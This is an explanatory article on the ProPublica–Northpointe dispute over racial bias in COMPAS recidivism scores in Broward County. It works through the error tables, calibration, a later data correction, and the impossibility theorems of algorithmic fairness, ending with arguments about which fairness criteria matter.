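# The COMPAS dispute and the impossibility theorems of algorithmic fairness

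## What did ProPublica find in the COMPAS scores, and how did Northpointe reply?

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is commercial software that courts, prisons and probation offices in the United States use to estimate how likely a person is to commit another crime. In May 2016 ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, reported that its scores were biased against Black defendants. The maker, Northpointe (now equivant), rejected the charge in July after analysing the same data. Most of the arithmetic on both sides was sound, but they had measured different things. Within months, researchers proved that no score can pass both sides' tests when groups reoffend at different measured rates. The case has become the standard example in research on algorithmic fairness.

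### The software and its users

Tim Brennan, then a statistics professor at the University of Colorado, and Dave Wells, who ran a corrections programme in Michigan, founded Northpointe in 1989. According to *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), the ProPublica article that began the dispute, they wanted a score that covered the major theories of why people commit crimes. COMPAS therefore rates nearly two dozen "criminogenic needs", such as substance abuse and social isolation, alongside the risk of reoffending. It uses the answers to 137 questions, some given by the defendant and others taken from criminal records. The questions include whether a parent ever went to prison and how often the defendant got into fights at school. None asks about race. According to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* (2018), most of the 137 belong to the needs scales and play no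 part in the risk score.

The recidivism score runs from 1 to 10. Northpointe labels 1 to 4 "Low", 5 to 7 "Medium" and 8 to 10 "High". Each score is a decile rank against a reference population, which the company calls a norm set, so a 7 does not mean a 70% chance of reoffending. According to the company's guide for practitioners, the score is meant to predict a new misdemeanor or felony offence within two years.

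Broward County, Florida, where ProPublica got its data, used the COMPAS score mainly to decide whether to release a defendant before trial. Some courts elsewhere used it in sentencing. In 2013 a Wisconsin judge looked at one man's scores, called them about as bad as they could be, and threw out a plea deal under which the prosecutor had recommended a year in county jail. He imposed two years in state prison instead. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered the use of COMPAS at sentencing in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*. It described COMPAS as a product for helping corrections staff place offenders, manage them and plan their treatment. In a passage quoted by the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, the court nonetheless let judges treat the score as a relevant factor at sentencing, provided it was not the determinative one.

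Wisconsin still relies on COMPAS, and its staff completed 29,181 assessments in the year to June 2025, according to the Wisconsin Department of Corrections' *Becky Young Recidivism Reduction Annual Report* (2025). The risk level helps determine who gets a place on a programme, how closely an agent supervises someone and what happens after a violation. California's prisons use COMPAS more narrowly, to identify needs and draw up rehabilitation plans, according to the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026). To predict new crimes, the state's prison department relies primarily on the California Static Risk Assessment, which uses fixed facts such as age and criminal history and involves no interview.

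### ProPublica's data and tables

ProPublica picked Broward County because it is large, used COMPAS in pretrial decisions and is in a state with strong open-records laws. The reporters obtained scores for all 18,610 people the county assessed in 2013 and 2014 through a public records request. They kept the 11,757 with a pretrial assessment, downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website, and matched these to the scores by name and date of birth. They checked 400 random cases and found errors in 3.75% of them.

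ProPublica's methods article, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, defines recidivism as a new arrest within two years. It excludes traffic tickets, some municipal violations and arrests for missing a court date. The reporters then set out to drop everyone with less than two years of follow-up, which left 7,214 people for the error tables.

To count errors they also had to turn a ten-point score into a yes-or-no prediction. They put the threshold at 5, so that medium and high scores both counted as higher risk, and cited Northpointe's own guide, which told practitioners that supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores than in low ones. The results for the two largest groups were these:

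| | Low (1–4) | Higher risk (5–10) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants who did not reoffend | 990 | 805 | 1,795 |
| Black defendants who reoffended | 532 | 1,369 | 1,901 |
| White defendants who did not reoffend | 1,139 | 349 | 1,488 |
| White defendants who reoffended | 461 | 505 | 966 |

Almost all the figures in the dispute come from these eight counts. The base rate, the share of a group that reoffended, was 51% for Black defendants (1,901 of 3,696) and 39% for white defendants (966 of 2,454).

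ProPublica got its headline figures by dividing each count by its row total. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people labelled higher risk among those who did not reoffend. It was 45% for Black defendants (805 out of 1,795) and 23% for white defendants (349 out of 1,488), so Black defendants who were not arrested again were about twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled higher risk. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share labelled low risk among those who did reoffend. It was higher for white defendants, at 48% (461 out of 966), than for Black defendants, at 28% (532 out of 1,901).

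Dividing down the columns gives the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of people labelled higher risk who went on to reoffend. It was 63% for Black defendants (1,369 of 2,174) and 59% for white defendants (505 of 854). ProPublica also published these figures and acknowledged that the score was right about equally often for both races.

The separate score for violent crime had a similar gap in false positives, 38% against 18%, and predicted far less well. Only 20% of the people it marked as higher risk were arrested for a violent crime in the follow-up period.

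Error tables do not adjust for differences in age or criminal record, so ProPublica also fitted a logistic regression, which models the log-odds of an outcome as a sum of contributions from several factors. The outcome was a higher-risk score, and the factors were race, age band, gender, number of prior offences, seriousness of the charge, and whether the person later reoffended. Among 6,172 defendants, the coefficient for being Black rather than white was 0.477, which multiplies the odds of a higher score by e^0.477, or about 1.6.

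ProPublica reported this as Black defendants being 45% more likely to get a higher score. That figure applies to only one kind of defendant, though it is easy to misread as an average. The model's constant of −1.526 corresponds to a white man aged 25 to 45 who faces a felony charge, has no priors and does not reoffend, and it gives him an 18% chance of a higher score. Adding 0.477, the coefficient for Black defendants, raises that chance to 26%, which is 45% more. With six prior offences, the chances become 52% and 64%, a relative increase of only 22%. The odds ratio of 1.6 is a safer summary because it is the same for every defendant in the model.

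Critics pointed out that it is odd to include later reoffending in a model of a score that comes before it. Including it means the regression compares people with the same outcome, as the FPR and FNR do. In that sense, the regression refines the error-rate test by also holding age, gender and criminal record fixed. But it doesn't control for education and employment, which Northpointe told ProPublica are part of its formula. Brennan conceded in an interview that it is hard to build a score without items that correlate with race, because accuracy falls when they are removed.

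### Northpointe's reply

In *Response to ProPublica*, a summary of its July 2016 report, equivant "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. The full report, by Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan, divided the counts in ProPublica's tables by the column totals to find how often each label was wrong. Among defendants labelled higher risk, 37% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants did not reoffend, so the label was wrong slightly more often for white defendants. A score has predictive parity when its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of people labelled higher risk who reoffend, is the same in each group. Northpointe held that COMPAS came close enough to this standard.

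Northpointe had a practical reason for dividing this way. A judge who sees a score can use the chance that a person with that score will reoffend, but not the error rate for people who won't reoffend, because the judge doesn't know who they are. ProPublica quotes Northpointe as saying that the error rates are of "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency".

Northpointe's other main measure was the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffended has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Northpointe reported an AUC of 0.69 for both races and called this accuracy equity. The AUC measures how well a score ranks people within a group, but not where the group as a whole sits on the scale, so two groups can have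 the same AUC and very different shares of people above a given threshold.

Northpointe attributed the gap in error rates to the difference in base rates, which were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With these base rates, a larger share of Black defendants will score above the threshold, including among those who never reoffend. Northpointe called the pattern "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups with different distributions of scores. It also objected that ProPublica had set the threshold too low, since grouping medium scores with high ones inflates false positives.

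In a technical response, ProPublica answered Northpointe's complaint about the threshold by saying that counting only scores of 8 to 10 as high risk makes the racial disparity worse. Both false positive rates fall, to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, but the ratio between them rises from about two to about three. ProPublica also objected to Northpointe's smoothed accuracy curves, saying that smoothing suits continuous measurements better than a ten-point scale and had hidden differences between the races. It conceded one error in a separate analysis, where time intervals overlapped for four of 10,985 people.

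ProPublica made an error about base rates. It cited the likelihood ratio, which is the share of reoffenders labelled higher risk divided by the share of non-reoffenders with the same label. The ratio was 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants. ProPublica concluded that a white defendant with a higher score is more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one, but its own table contradicts this. A likelihood ratio measures how much the label should shift the starting odds, which differed between the two groups. The odds of reoffending went from 1.06 to 1.70 for Black defendants and from 0.65 to 1.45 for white defendants. The label was more informative about white defendants, but Black defendants with the label were still somewhat more likely to reoffend.

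ProPublica's plain-language reply contains a similar confusion. It presents the 45% and 23% as shares of the defendants labelled higher risk, when they are shares of the defendants who did not reoffend. A table row in the original article had made this mistake easy, because its heading, "Labeled Higher Risk, But Didn't Re-Offend", fits either reading. The reply also contains a better argument. At this threshold, COMPAS overpredicted reoffending for Black defendants, of whom 59% were labelled higher risk and 51% reoffended, and underpredicted it for white defendants, of whom 35% were labelled higher risk and 39% reoffended. Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, told ProPublica that such a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's point of view and yet "from the perspective of a criminal defendant it could be biased".

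### The calibration argument

Researchers outside Northpointe also supported its side. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp reanalyzed ProPublica's data in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, published in a federal probation journal in September 2016. They said they were not advocating for COMPAS or for risk scores at sentencing. They objected that ProPublica had ignored a long-established standard for test bias in psychology and educational testing. Under that standard, a test is biased if the same score goes with different outcomes in different groups, and a higher average score for one group is not enough to prove bias.

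So they ran the regression in the opposite direction, predicting rearrest from the score. Each extra point on the scale multiplied the odds of rearrest by about 1.3. Once the score was in the model, race added nothing statistically significant, and neither did an interaction term that would have picked up a score working differently for Black and white defendants. The raw rearrest rates point the same way:

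| Risk band | White defendants rearrested | Black defendants rearrested |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 29% | 35% |
| Medium | 53% | 56% |
| High | 73% | 75% |

This is the weaker version of what later papers call calibration within groups, in which people with the same score reoffend at roughly the same rate, whatever their race. The match is looser among low scorers, where the rates differ by six points. Black defendants in that group reoffended more often than white defendants with the same label.

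ProPublica had looked for a difference of this kind in a model of time to rearrest. In that model, high-scoring white defendants were 3.61 times as likely to reoffend as low-scoring ones, while the ratio for Black defendants was 2.99. The difference narrowly missed the usual cut-off for significance (p = 0.057), but ProPublica treated it as real. Flores and colleagues harshly criticized this, and the sample size of over 10,000 supports their criticism.

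They had less success challenging the error rates. They too objected to ProPublica's threshold, and recounted the errors with medium scores grouped with low ones. In their slightly smaller sample, the false positive rate was 14% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, compared with 42% and 22% at ProPublica's threshold. Both rates fell, but the rate for Black defendants was still higher.

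They also argued that ProPublica was wrong to test the recidivism scale on pretrial defendants, because Northpointe had developed it for people on probation or parole. But Broward County was using the scale to decide whether to release pretrial defendants. If the scale was wrong for them, the criticism applies to the county first and to ProPublica second.

### A mistake in the data

All these analyses shared an error that nobody pointed out for three years. ProPublica had collected criminal records up to 1 April 2016, so anyone assessed after 1 April 2014 had less than two years of follow-up. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, plotted the defendants by assessment date and saw that ProPublica had dropped people assessed after 1 April 2014 only if they had no new arrest, and had kept those who had already reoffended. This left 998 extra recidivists in the data and raised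 the overall recidivism rate from 36.2% to 45.1%.

| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| FPR | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |
| FNR | 28% | 28% | 48% | 49% |
| PPV | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |

ProPublica's main finding still holds. The mistake did not affect the false positive rate, which is calculated only from people who did not reoffend. The false negative rate could have changed, but the extra recidivists had scores similar to those of the other recidivists, with 62% labelled higher risk compared with 63% of the others.

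The correction changes Northpointe's figures more. The company had reported that 37% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants labelled higher risk did not reoffend. The corrected figures are 45% and 51%, and the gap in PPV between the races grows from about four points to about six. Corrected recidivism is lower at every score from 1 to 10, so the rearrest rates Flores and colleagues reported are also too high. Barenstein points out that neither Flores and colleagues nor Northpointe noticed the problem, although both had checked the data for faults.

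### The quarrel over age

Rudin, Wang and Coker had already rebuilt the data from ProPublica's original database while trying to reverse engineer the COMPAS formula. They argue that ProPublica's regression wrongly assumed a linear effect of age. If a model gets the shape of the age effect wrong, and Black and white defendants differ in age, some of the effect of age will show up as an effect of race. ProPublica's published model uses three age bands instead of a linear term, but it raises a similar concern because it treats a man of 26 and a man of 44 as the same age. Age was also the strongest predictor of a higher score that ProPublica found, so treating it crudely matters more than treating any other variable crudely. The race coefficient of 0.477 is therefore weak evidence that race, or a hidden proxy for it, affects the score.

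Rudin, Wang and Coker also report that a model with age as its only input fails ProPublica's error-rate test about as badly as COMPAS does. Younger people get rearrested more often. If one group of defendants is younger than another, a rule based only on age will label more of that group higher risk, including more of those who never reoffend. A gap in error rates of the size ProPublica found can therefore arise without any questions about parents, friends or schooling.

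Outsiders have a hard time establishing how COMPAS treats age. Northpointe gave ProPublica the basics of its formula in 2016 but withheld the calculations as proprietary. When outside researchers described the model in print two years later, the company, by then renamed equivant, replied that they had misidentified its inputs. Rudin, Wang and Coker consider this secrecy a bigger problem than the one ProPublica raised, and want courts to use models whose workings anyone can check.

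## Why can no risk score pass both tests?

When base rates are unequal, almost any score fails either ProPublica's test or Northpointe's, so publishing the COMPAS formula would not have ended their argument. According to ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*, four groups of researchers reached this conclusion independently. Two of their papers contain the best-known theorems. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) covers yes-or-no labels such as "higher risk", and *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) covers scores that stand for probabilities.

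### The criteria

Let Y be 1 for a person who reoffends and 0 for a person who does not. Let S be the person's score and t the threshold, so that everyone with S ≥ t gets the higher-risk label. Each criterion requires something to hold in every group:

| Criterion | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Predictive parity | P(Y = 1 given S ≥ t), the PPV, is the same in each group |
| Error rate balance | P(S ≥ t given Y = 0), the FPR, and P(S < t given Y = 1), the FNR, are each the same in every group |
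| Calibration within groups | P(Y = 1 given S = s) equals s in each group |
| Calibration, weaker version | P(Y = 1 given S = s) is the same in each group |
| Balance for the negative class | The average of S among people with Y = 0 is the same in each group |
| Balance for the positive class | The average of S among people with Y = 1 is the same in each group |
| Statistical parity | P(S ≥ t) is the same in each group |

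Predictive parity and calibration concern how often the outcome occurs among people with a given score, while error rate balance and the two balance conditions concern how people who had the same outcome were scored.

Chouldechova points out that a score can be calibrated and still fail predictive parity at a particular threshold. If 9s and 10s make up a larger share of the scores above the threshold for Black defendants than for white defendants, PPV will be higher for Black defendants, even though a 9 corresponds to the same reoffending rate in both groups.

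Statistical parity does not depend on the outcome. Chouldechova finds it hard to justify in recidivism prediction and leaves it aside. Kleinberg and colleagues show that statistical parity conflicts with calibration whenever base rates differ, because a calibrated score's average in each group equals that group's base rate.

### Chouldechova's identity

Take a group of N people with base rate p. Of these, Np reoffend, and the label catches a share 1 − FNR of them, which makes Np(1 − FNR) true positives. The other N(1 − p) do not reoffend, and the label wrongly covers a share FPR of them, which makes N(1 − p)FPR false positives. By the definition of PPV, the ratio of false to true positives is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Setting this equal to the ratio of the two counts and solving for the FPR gives

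FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

This equation holds for any label in any group because it only rearranges the counts in a two-by-two table. If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, the first term differs and the other two do not, so the FPRs must differ.

In the Broward tables, the base-rate odds, p/(1 − p), are 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. Suppose the label were equally reliable for both groups, at the white PPV of 59.1%, and missed the same share of reoffenders, at the white FNR of 47.7%. The FPR for Black defendants would be 1.06 × 0.69 × 0.52, or about 38%, against 23.5% for white defendants. The ratio between the two rates, 1.63, equals the ratio of the base-rate odds. With Barenstein's corrected base rates of 43% and 30%, it would be nearly 1.8.

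The actual false positive rate for Black defendants was even higher, at 45%. COMPAS flagged 72% of Black reoffenders but only 52% of white ones, and flagging more reoffenders at a similar positive predictive value produces more false positives.

Suppose instead that both groups have the white error rates. The identity then gives a PPV of about 70% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants. Among defendants labeled low-risk, 40% of the Black defendants would reoffend, compared with 29% of the white defendants. Chouldechova tried something similar with the real COMPAS scores, reinterpreting them so that they were wrong equally often about both races. ProPublica reports that the PPV for Black defendants rose from 63% to 69%, while the PPV for white defendants stayed at 59%.

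Her paper lists three ways to tune a classifier, each of which gives up one of the equalities. Here they are with the Broward base rates, leaving the label for white defendants as it was:

| | FPR | FNR | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| White defendants, observed | 23% | 48% | 59% |
| Black defendants, observed | 45% | 28% | 63% |
| Black defendants, if FNRs may differ | 23% | 68% | 59% |
| Black defendants, if FPRs may differ | 38% | 48% | 59% |
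| Black defendants, if PPVs may differ | 23% | 48% | 70% |

Letting the FNRs differ would substantially reduce accuracy, according to Chouldechova, because the label would have to miss 68% of Black reoffenders to bring the FPR for Black defendants down to the white level. She suggests that letting the PPVs differ may be the best choice in at least some cases, because letting the FPRs or FNRs differ can narrow the gap in penalties among one set of defendants and widen it among another. A court system could let the PPVs differ by setting a different threshold for each group.

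Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues made Northpointe's point about base rates precise in *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased*, published in the Washington Post in October 2016. If the low-risk and higher-risk categories each have the same reoffending rate for both races, as they roughly did in Broward, then the group that reoffends more must have a larger share of its members in the higher-risk category. A larger share of its non-reoffenders must also be in that category.

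This argument assumes slightly more than Chouldechova's, since people labeled low-risk must also reoffend at the same rate in both races. But it shows the direction of the gap: the group with the higher base rate has the higher FPR and the lower FNR, which is the pattern ProPublica found.

### The theorem for scores

The conflict remains even with a finer score, which keeps information that a label loses. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can satisfy calibration within groups and both balance conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or perfect prediction is possible.

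The proof uses only averages. If the score is calibrated in a group with base rate p, 30% of the group's members with a score of 0.3 reoffend, so their scores add up to the number of reoffenders among them. The same is true at every other score, so the scores of the whole group add up to its total number of reoffenders, and the average score is p.

Now let x be the average score of people who do not reoffend and y the average score of people who do. Weighting each by its share of the group gives

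(1 − p)x + py = p

The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups, so one pair of values has to satisfy this equation for two different values of p. The equation can be rearranged as x = [p/(1 − p)](1 − y), which is a straight line through the point x = 0, y = 1, with a slope that depends on the base rate p. Two such lines with different base rates cross only at that point, so non-reoffenders must average 0 and reoffenders must average 1. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, every non-reoffender must score exactly 0 and every reoffender exactly 1.

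If the base rates are equal, the two lines coincide and the conflict disappears. A score that gives everyone the shared base rate then meets all three conditions, but doesn't distinguish between people. A more informative score may also meet them. Kleinberg and colleagues show that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete when people with the same recorded features must get the same score. NP-complete problems are among the hardest of those whose solutions are easy to check.

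A small example shows how the averages separate. Suppose a calibrated score takes only two values, 0.2 and 0.8, and each group has 1,000 people:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People with score 0.2 | 500, of whom 100 reoffend | 750, of whom 150 reoffend |
| People with score 0.8 | 500, of whom 400 reoffend | 250, of whom 200 reoffend |
| Base rate | 50% | 35% |
| Average score of reoffenders | 0.68 | 0.54 |
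| Average score of non-reoffenders | 0.32 | 0.25 |

The reoffenders in group 1 have an average score of (100 × 0.2 + 400 × 0.8)/500, or 0.68. In group 2 most people have the low score, including many who go on to reoffend, which lowers the reoffenders' average to 0.54. Both balance conditions fail, although each score corresponds to the same reoffending rate in both groups.

If a court labels everyone with a score of 0.8 as higher risk, the PPV is 80% in both groups. The FPR is 20% in group 1 and 8% in group 2, while the FNR is 20% in group 1 and 43% in group 2. The error rates follow the same pattern as in Broward, but here the PPVs are exactly equal.

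### What the theorems assume

Both theorems take the recorded outcomes as given and assume nothing about how the scores were produced, so they apply equally to a judge's private estimates, a points system on paper and a machine learning model. Kleinberg and colleagues even assume that the true reoffending rate is known for every combination of recorded features, and the conflict remains. More data would remove the conflict only if it made prediction perfect.

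The theorem holds whether or not a scoring rule uses race, because the rule takes a person's features as input and race can be one of them. It also applies outside criminal justice. "Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores" gives the example of a test for carriers of a disease that is more common in women than in men, where any imperfect risk estimate must fail at least one of the three conditions.

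Kleinberg and colleagues' result also covers labels, if one treats the reoffending rate among people with a label as their score. Calibration then requires people with the same label to reoffend at the same rate in each group, for both the higher-risk and the low-risk label. Chouldechova's identity requires this only for the higher-risk label, so it rules out more cases, but it has an exception that her paper does not spell out. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) shows that equal PPVs and equal error rates are compatible with different base rates if the label has no true positives or no false positives. For example, a label that picks out exactly half of the reoffenders in each group and nobody else has a PPV of 100%, an FPR of 0 and an FNR of 50% in both groups, whatever their base rates. COMPAS is far from this exception, because four in ten of its higher-risk labels in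 Broward were wrong.

*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) derives versions of both theorems from a single statement about independence. The weaker form of calibration means race adds no information about the outcome once the score is known. Equal error rates mean race adds no information about the score once the outcome is known. Except in special cases such as perfect prediction, both conditions can hold only if race is unrelated to both the score and the outcome, in which case the base rates are equal.

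Kleinberg and colleagues' calibration condition does not strictly fit COMPAS, because a decile score of 7 is not a probability. But if each score corresponds to the same reoffending rate in every group, one can replace the scores with those rates and apply the theorem. The balance conditions then concern average rates instead of average deciles. Full calibration is also not necessary for the proof, which uses only the group averages. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, showed that it is enough for the two groups' average scores to differ by as much as their base rates do.

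### How close can a score come?

Few people would insist on exact equality, so it matters how quickly the conflict fades when small differences are acceptable. Kleinberg and colleagues prove an approximate version of their theorem. Suppose all three conditions hold to within a relative error of ε, so that with ε = 0.01 the quantities that should match are within about 1% of each other. Then either the base rates differ by at most f(ε), or the average score of reoffenders is at least 1 − f(ε) in both groups, where

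f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4)

Because of the square root, this limit loosens quickly as the permitted error grows. An error of 1% gives an f(ε) of about 0.105, and an error of 5% gives 0.32. The Broward base rates are 12 percentage points apart, so once the permitted error passes about 1.2%, they count as approximately equal and the theorem places no limit on the score.

Matsui Smola and Smola give a sharper result that avoids the square root. Write p₁, x₁ and y₁ for the base rate and the two average scores in group 1, and likewise for group 2. For a calibrated score, subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives

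(p₁ − p₂)(x₁ + 1 − y₁) = p₂(y₁ − y₂) + (1 − p₂)(x₁ − x₂)

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the two balance gaps. The left-hand side is the difference in base rates times the score's total error in group 1, which is the non-reoffenders' average score plus the distance of the reoffenders' average score from 1. In the two-score example, this product is 0.15 × 0.64, or about 0.10. A score that gives everyone in a group that group's base rate has a total error of 1, so its gaps are as large as the difference in base rates. Better prediction lowers the total error and shrinks the gaps in proportion.

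COMPAS is close to the uninformative end of the range. Suppose we score each Broward defendant by the reoffense rate among defendants of the same race with the same label. Black non-reoffenders then average 0.48 and white non-reoffenders 0.36, while Black reoffenders average 0.55 and white reoffenders 0.45. These gaps of 12 and 10 points are nearly as large as the gap in base rates. For a calibrated score to reduce both gaps to five points, the total error for Black defendants would have to fall from 0.92 to about 0.41.

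Chouldechova's approximate result at first seems more encouraging. She kept the base rate for Black defendants at its observed value, let their PPV differ from white defendants' PPV by up to 5, 10 or 12.5 points, and plotted the pairs of error rates that become possible. If the PPVs must be equal, the possible pairs lie on a line. Allowing even a small difference expands the line into a region that she describes as quite large. Her identity implies that a five-point allowance makes about 15% of all conceivable pairs of FPR and FNR possible.

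This does not contradict the approximate theorem, which rules anything out in Broward only when every condition holds to within about 1%. A large region also does not mean that equal error rates are achievable. At five points, the region does not include the error rates of white defendants. Matching those rates requires a PPV of 70% for Black defendants, 11 points above the white figure, which only the widest of her three bands allows.

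Allowing small differences in all three measures works better than loosening the PPV alone. If Black defendants had an FPR of 28.4%, an FNR of 52.6% and a PPV of 63.9%, each figure would be within five points of the white one. Five points is about the smallest margin that works if the white rates stay the same. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) counted such combinations for many pairs of base rates and found plenty at a five-point margin when the base rates were less than 20 points apart. Some of these combinations are arithmetically possible but unattractive. The one for Broward would mean missing 53% of Black reoffenders, whereas COMPAS missed 28%.

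## Do unequal error rates show that a score is unfair?

The theorems show that COMPAS could not pass both ProPublica's test and Northpointe's, but they don't establish which test matters more. ProPublica's defenders argue that unequal error rates harm Black defendants who never reoffend. Their opponents reply that an accurate score will produce unequal error rates whenever groups differ in risk, so unequal rates are not evidence of bias.

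### Who pays for the errors

Chouldechova starts from what a court does with the label. Suppose a higher-risk label brings a penalty of t_max and a low-risk label brings t_min. Someone who does not reoffend gets the harsher penalty with a probability equal to the FPR, so the average penalty for such people is t_min + (t_max − t_min) × FPR. Subtracting the white average from the Black average gives

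gap in average penalty = (t_max − t_min) × (Black FPR − white FPR)

(Her definition of the policy swaps the two penalties, but the proof has them right.) If defendants with the label served twelve months in jail and those without it served none, Black defendants in Broward who did not reoffend would serve 2.6 months more on average than white defendants who did not. Among those who did reoffend, Black defendants would serve 2.4 months more on average, because white reoffenders receive the label less often.

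Longer criminal records explain only part of the gap in FPRs, which persists among defendants with few prior offences, including those charged only with a misdemeanor. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a higher-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and 1.72 times as high after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, priors and the seriousness of the charge. Her adjustment assumes a linear effect of age, so it is open to the objection that Rudin, Wang and Coker raised against ProPublica.

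She also gave the Broward defendants hypothetical sentences from ranges modelled on Pennsylvania's guidelines. Black defendants got longer sentences on average whether or not they reoffended, except for the most serious felonies, where the sample was small. All of this assumes that a high score brings a penalty. If it brings treatment or other help, a false positive may benefit the defendant.

Deborah Hellman, a law professor, makes a more general case in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). In her view, equal predictive accuracy concerns what a judge should believe about a person with a given score, while fairness usually concerns how institutions treat people. She therefore looks at the ratio of false positives to false negatives. In Broward, most of COMPAS's errors about Black defendants overstated their risk, with 805 false positives and 532 false negatives, a ratio of 1.5. For white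 defendants, most errors understated risk, with 349 false positives and 461 false negatives, a ratio of 0.76.

Hellman treats such a difference as a reason to suspect unfairness, not as unfairness in itself. She is right to be cautious, because the ratio can differ even when both groups have a calibrated score and face the same threshold. In the two-score example from the discussion of the theorems, it is 1 in one group and 1/3 in the other.

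### One threshold, different error rates

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, explain why error rates differ between groups. Suppose a court knows each defendant's true risk, meaning the reoffending rate among people with the same recorded features. If preventing a crime does twice as much good as detaining someone does harm, the court should detain everyone whose risk is at least 50%, whatever their race. This rule treats equally risky people alike, but the FPR also depends on how many people are far below the threshold and how many are far above it, and groups generally differ in both.

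Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Whether a court applies the same standard to everyone depends on how it treats people at the margin, just above and just below the threshold, but error rates also include people far from it.

One of the paper's hypothetical cases shows that a group's FPR can fall without anyone being treated better. Prosecutors start charging Black residents with minor drug offences, and the new defendants are all low risk and go home before trial. The policy arguably harms Black residents, but it lowers the FPR for Black defendants because it adds people only to the denominator. In ProPublica's table, 1,000 extra defendants who score low and do not reoffend would cut the rate from 45% to 29%, although the same 805 people would still be wrongly labelled.

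A court would generally need a different risk threshold for each race to equalize false positive rates. Corbett-Davies and Goel calculate these thresholds for violent crime in Broward, assuming that society would accept four detentions to prevent one violent crime, which implies a single threshold of 25%. Equal false positive rates would instead require thresholds of 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (They print these two figures the other way round, but they also describe the white threshold as too strict, which fits only the order given here.) A white defendant with a 20% risk would then be detained, while a Black defendant with a 30% risk would be released. US courts would probably subject such a rule to strict scrutiny, their most demanding test of official racial classifications.

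Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, estimated the cost in public safety. They took 3,377 Black and white defendants from ProPublica's data and trained their own model to predict arrest for a violent crime within two years. They then compared several rules, each of which detained 30% of defendants, with the rule that would prevent the most violent crime:

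| Rule | Share of detainees whom the safest rule would release | Estimated increase in violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Equal FPRs | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

The safest rule used one threshold for everyone and detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Its false positive rates were 32% and 14%, a larger ratio than ProPublica found in COMPAS. A court that adopted this rule would hold everyone to the same standard but still do worse on ProPublica's test.

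These estimates measure crime by arrests and hold the number of detainees fixed. A court could instead detain fewer people of every race, or replace jail with community supervision, as Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest. In Chouldechova's formula, supervision reduces the penalty range, which narrows the gap in penalties even if the error rates stay the same.

The threshold argument shows that unequal FPRs are poor evidence of a double standard, but the penalty gap is real whatever caused it. A single threshold is also best only if detention does the same harm whoever is detained. Corbett-Davies and Goel grant that detaining Black defendants might do more social harm, which could justify separate thresholds. They object to choosing thresholds to make error rates match. In the expanded version of the paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) argue that formal fairness criteria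 typically lead to policies that are Pareto dominated, meaning that some other policy would serve all the decision-maker's goals better.

### Coins in two rooms

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden asks whether any of the statistical criteria is necessary for fairness. He imagines people in two rooms, each holding a coin marked with its chance of landing heads. An algorithm uses that chance as the score and predicts heads if it is above 50%. The algorithm ignores which room a person is in, and it is hard to see how it could be unfair.

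Suppose room A has ten coins with an 80% chance of heads and ten with a 20% chance, while room B has ten at 60% and ten at 40%. The expected results are:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of heads | 50% | 50% |
| FPR | 20% | 40% |
| FNR | 20% | 40% |
| PPV | 80% | 60% |

The score is calibrated in both rooms, but it violates error rate balance. It also violates predictive parity, the criterion Northpointe relied on. The impossibility theorems do not explain these violations, because the two rooms have equal base rates. Hedden concludes that, of the criteria he considers, only calibration within groups could be a requirement of fairness.

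Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, similarly argues that equality of false positive rates, ProPublica's main measure, "does not track anything about fairness". If Long is right, giving up equal false positive rates to keep calibration involves no loss of fairness, though computer scientists often describe the conflict between them as a trade-off between two kinds of fairness.

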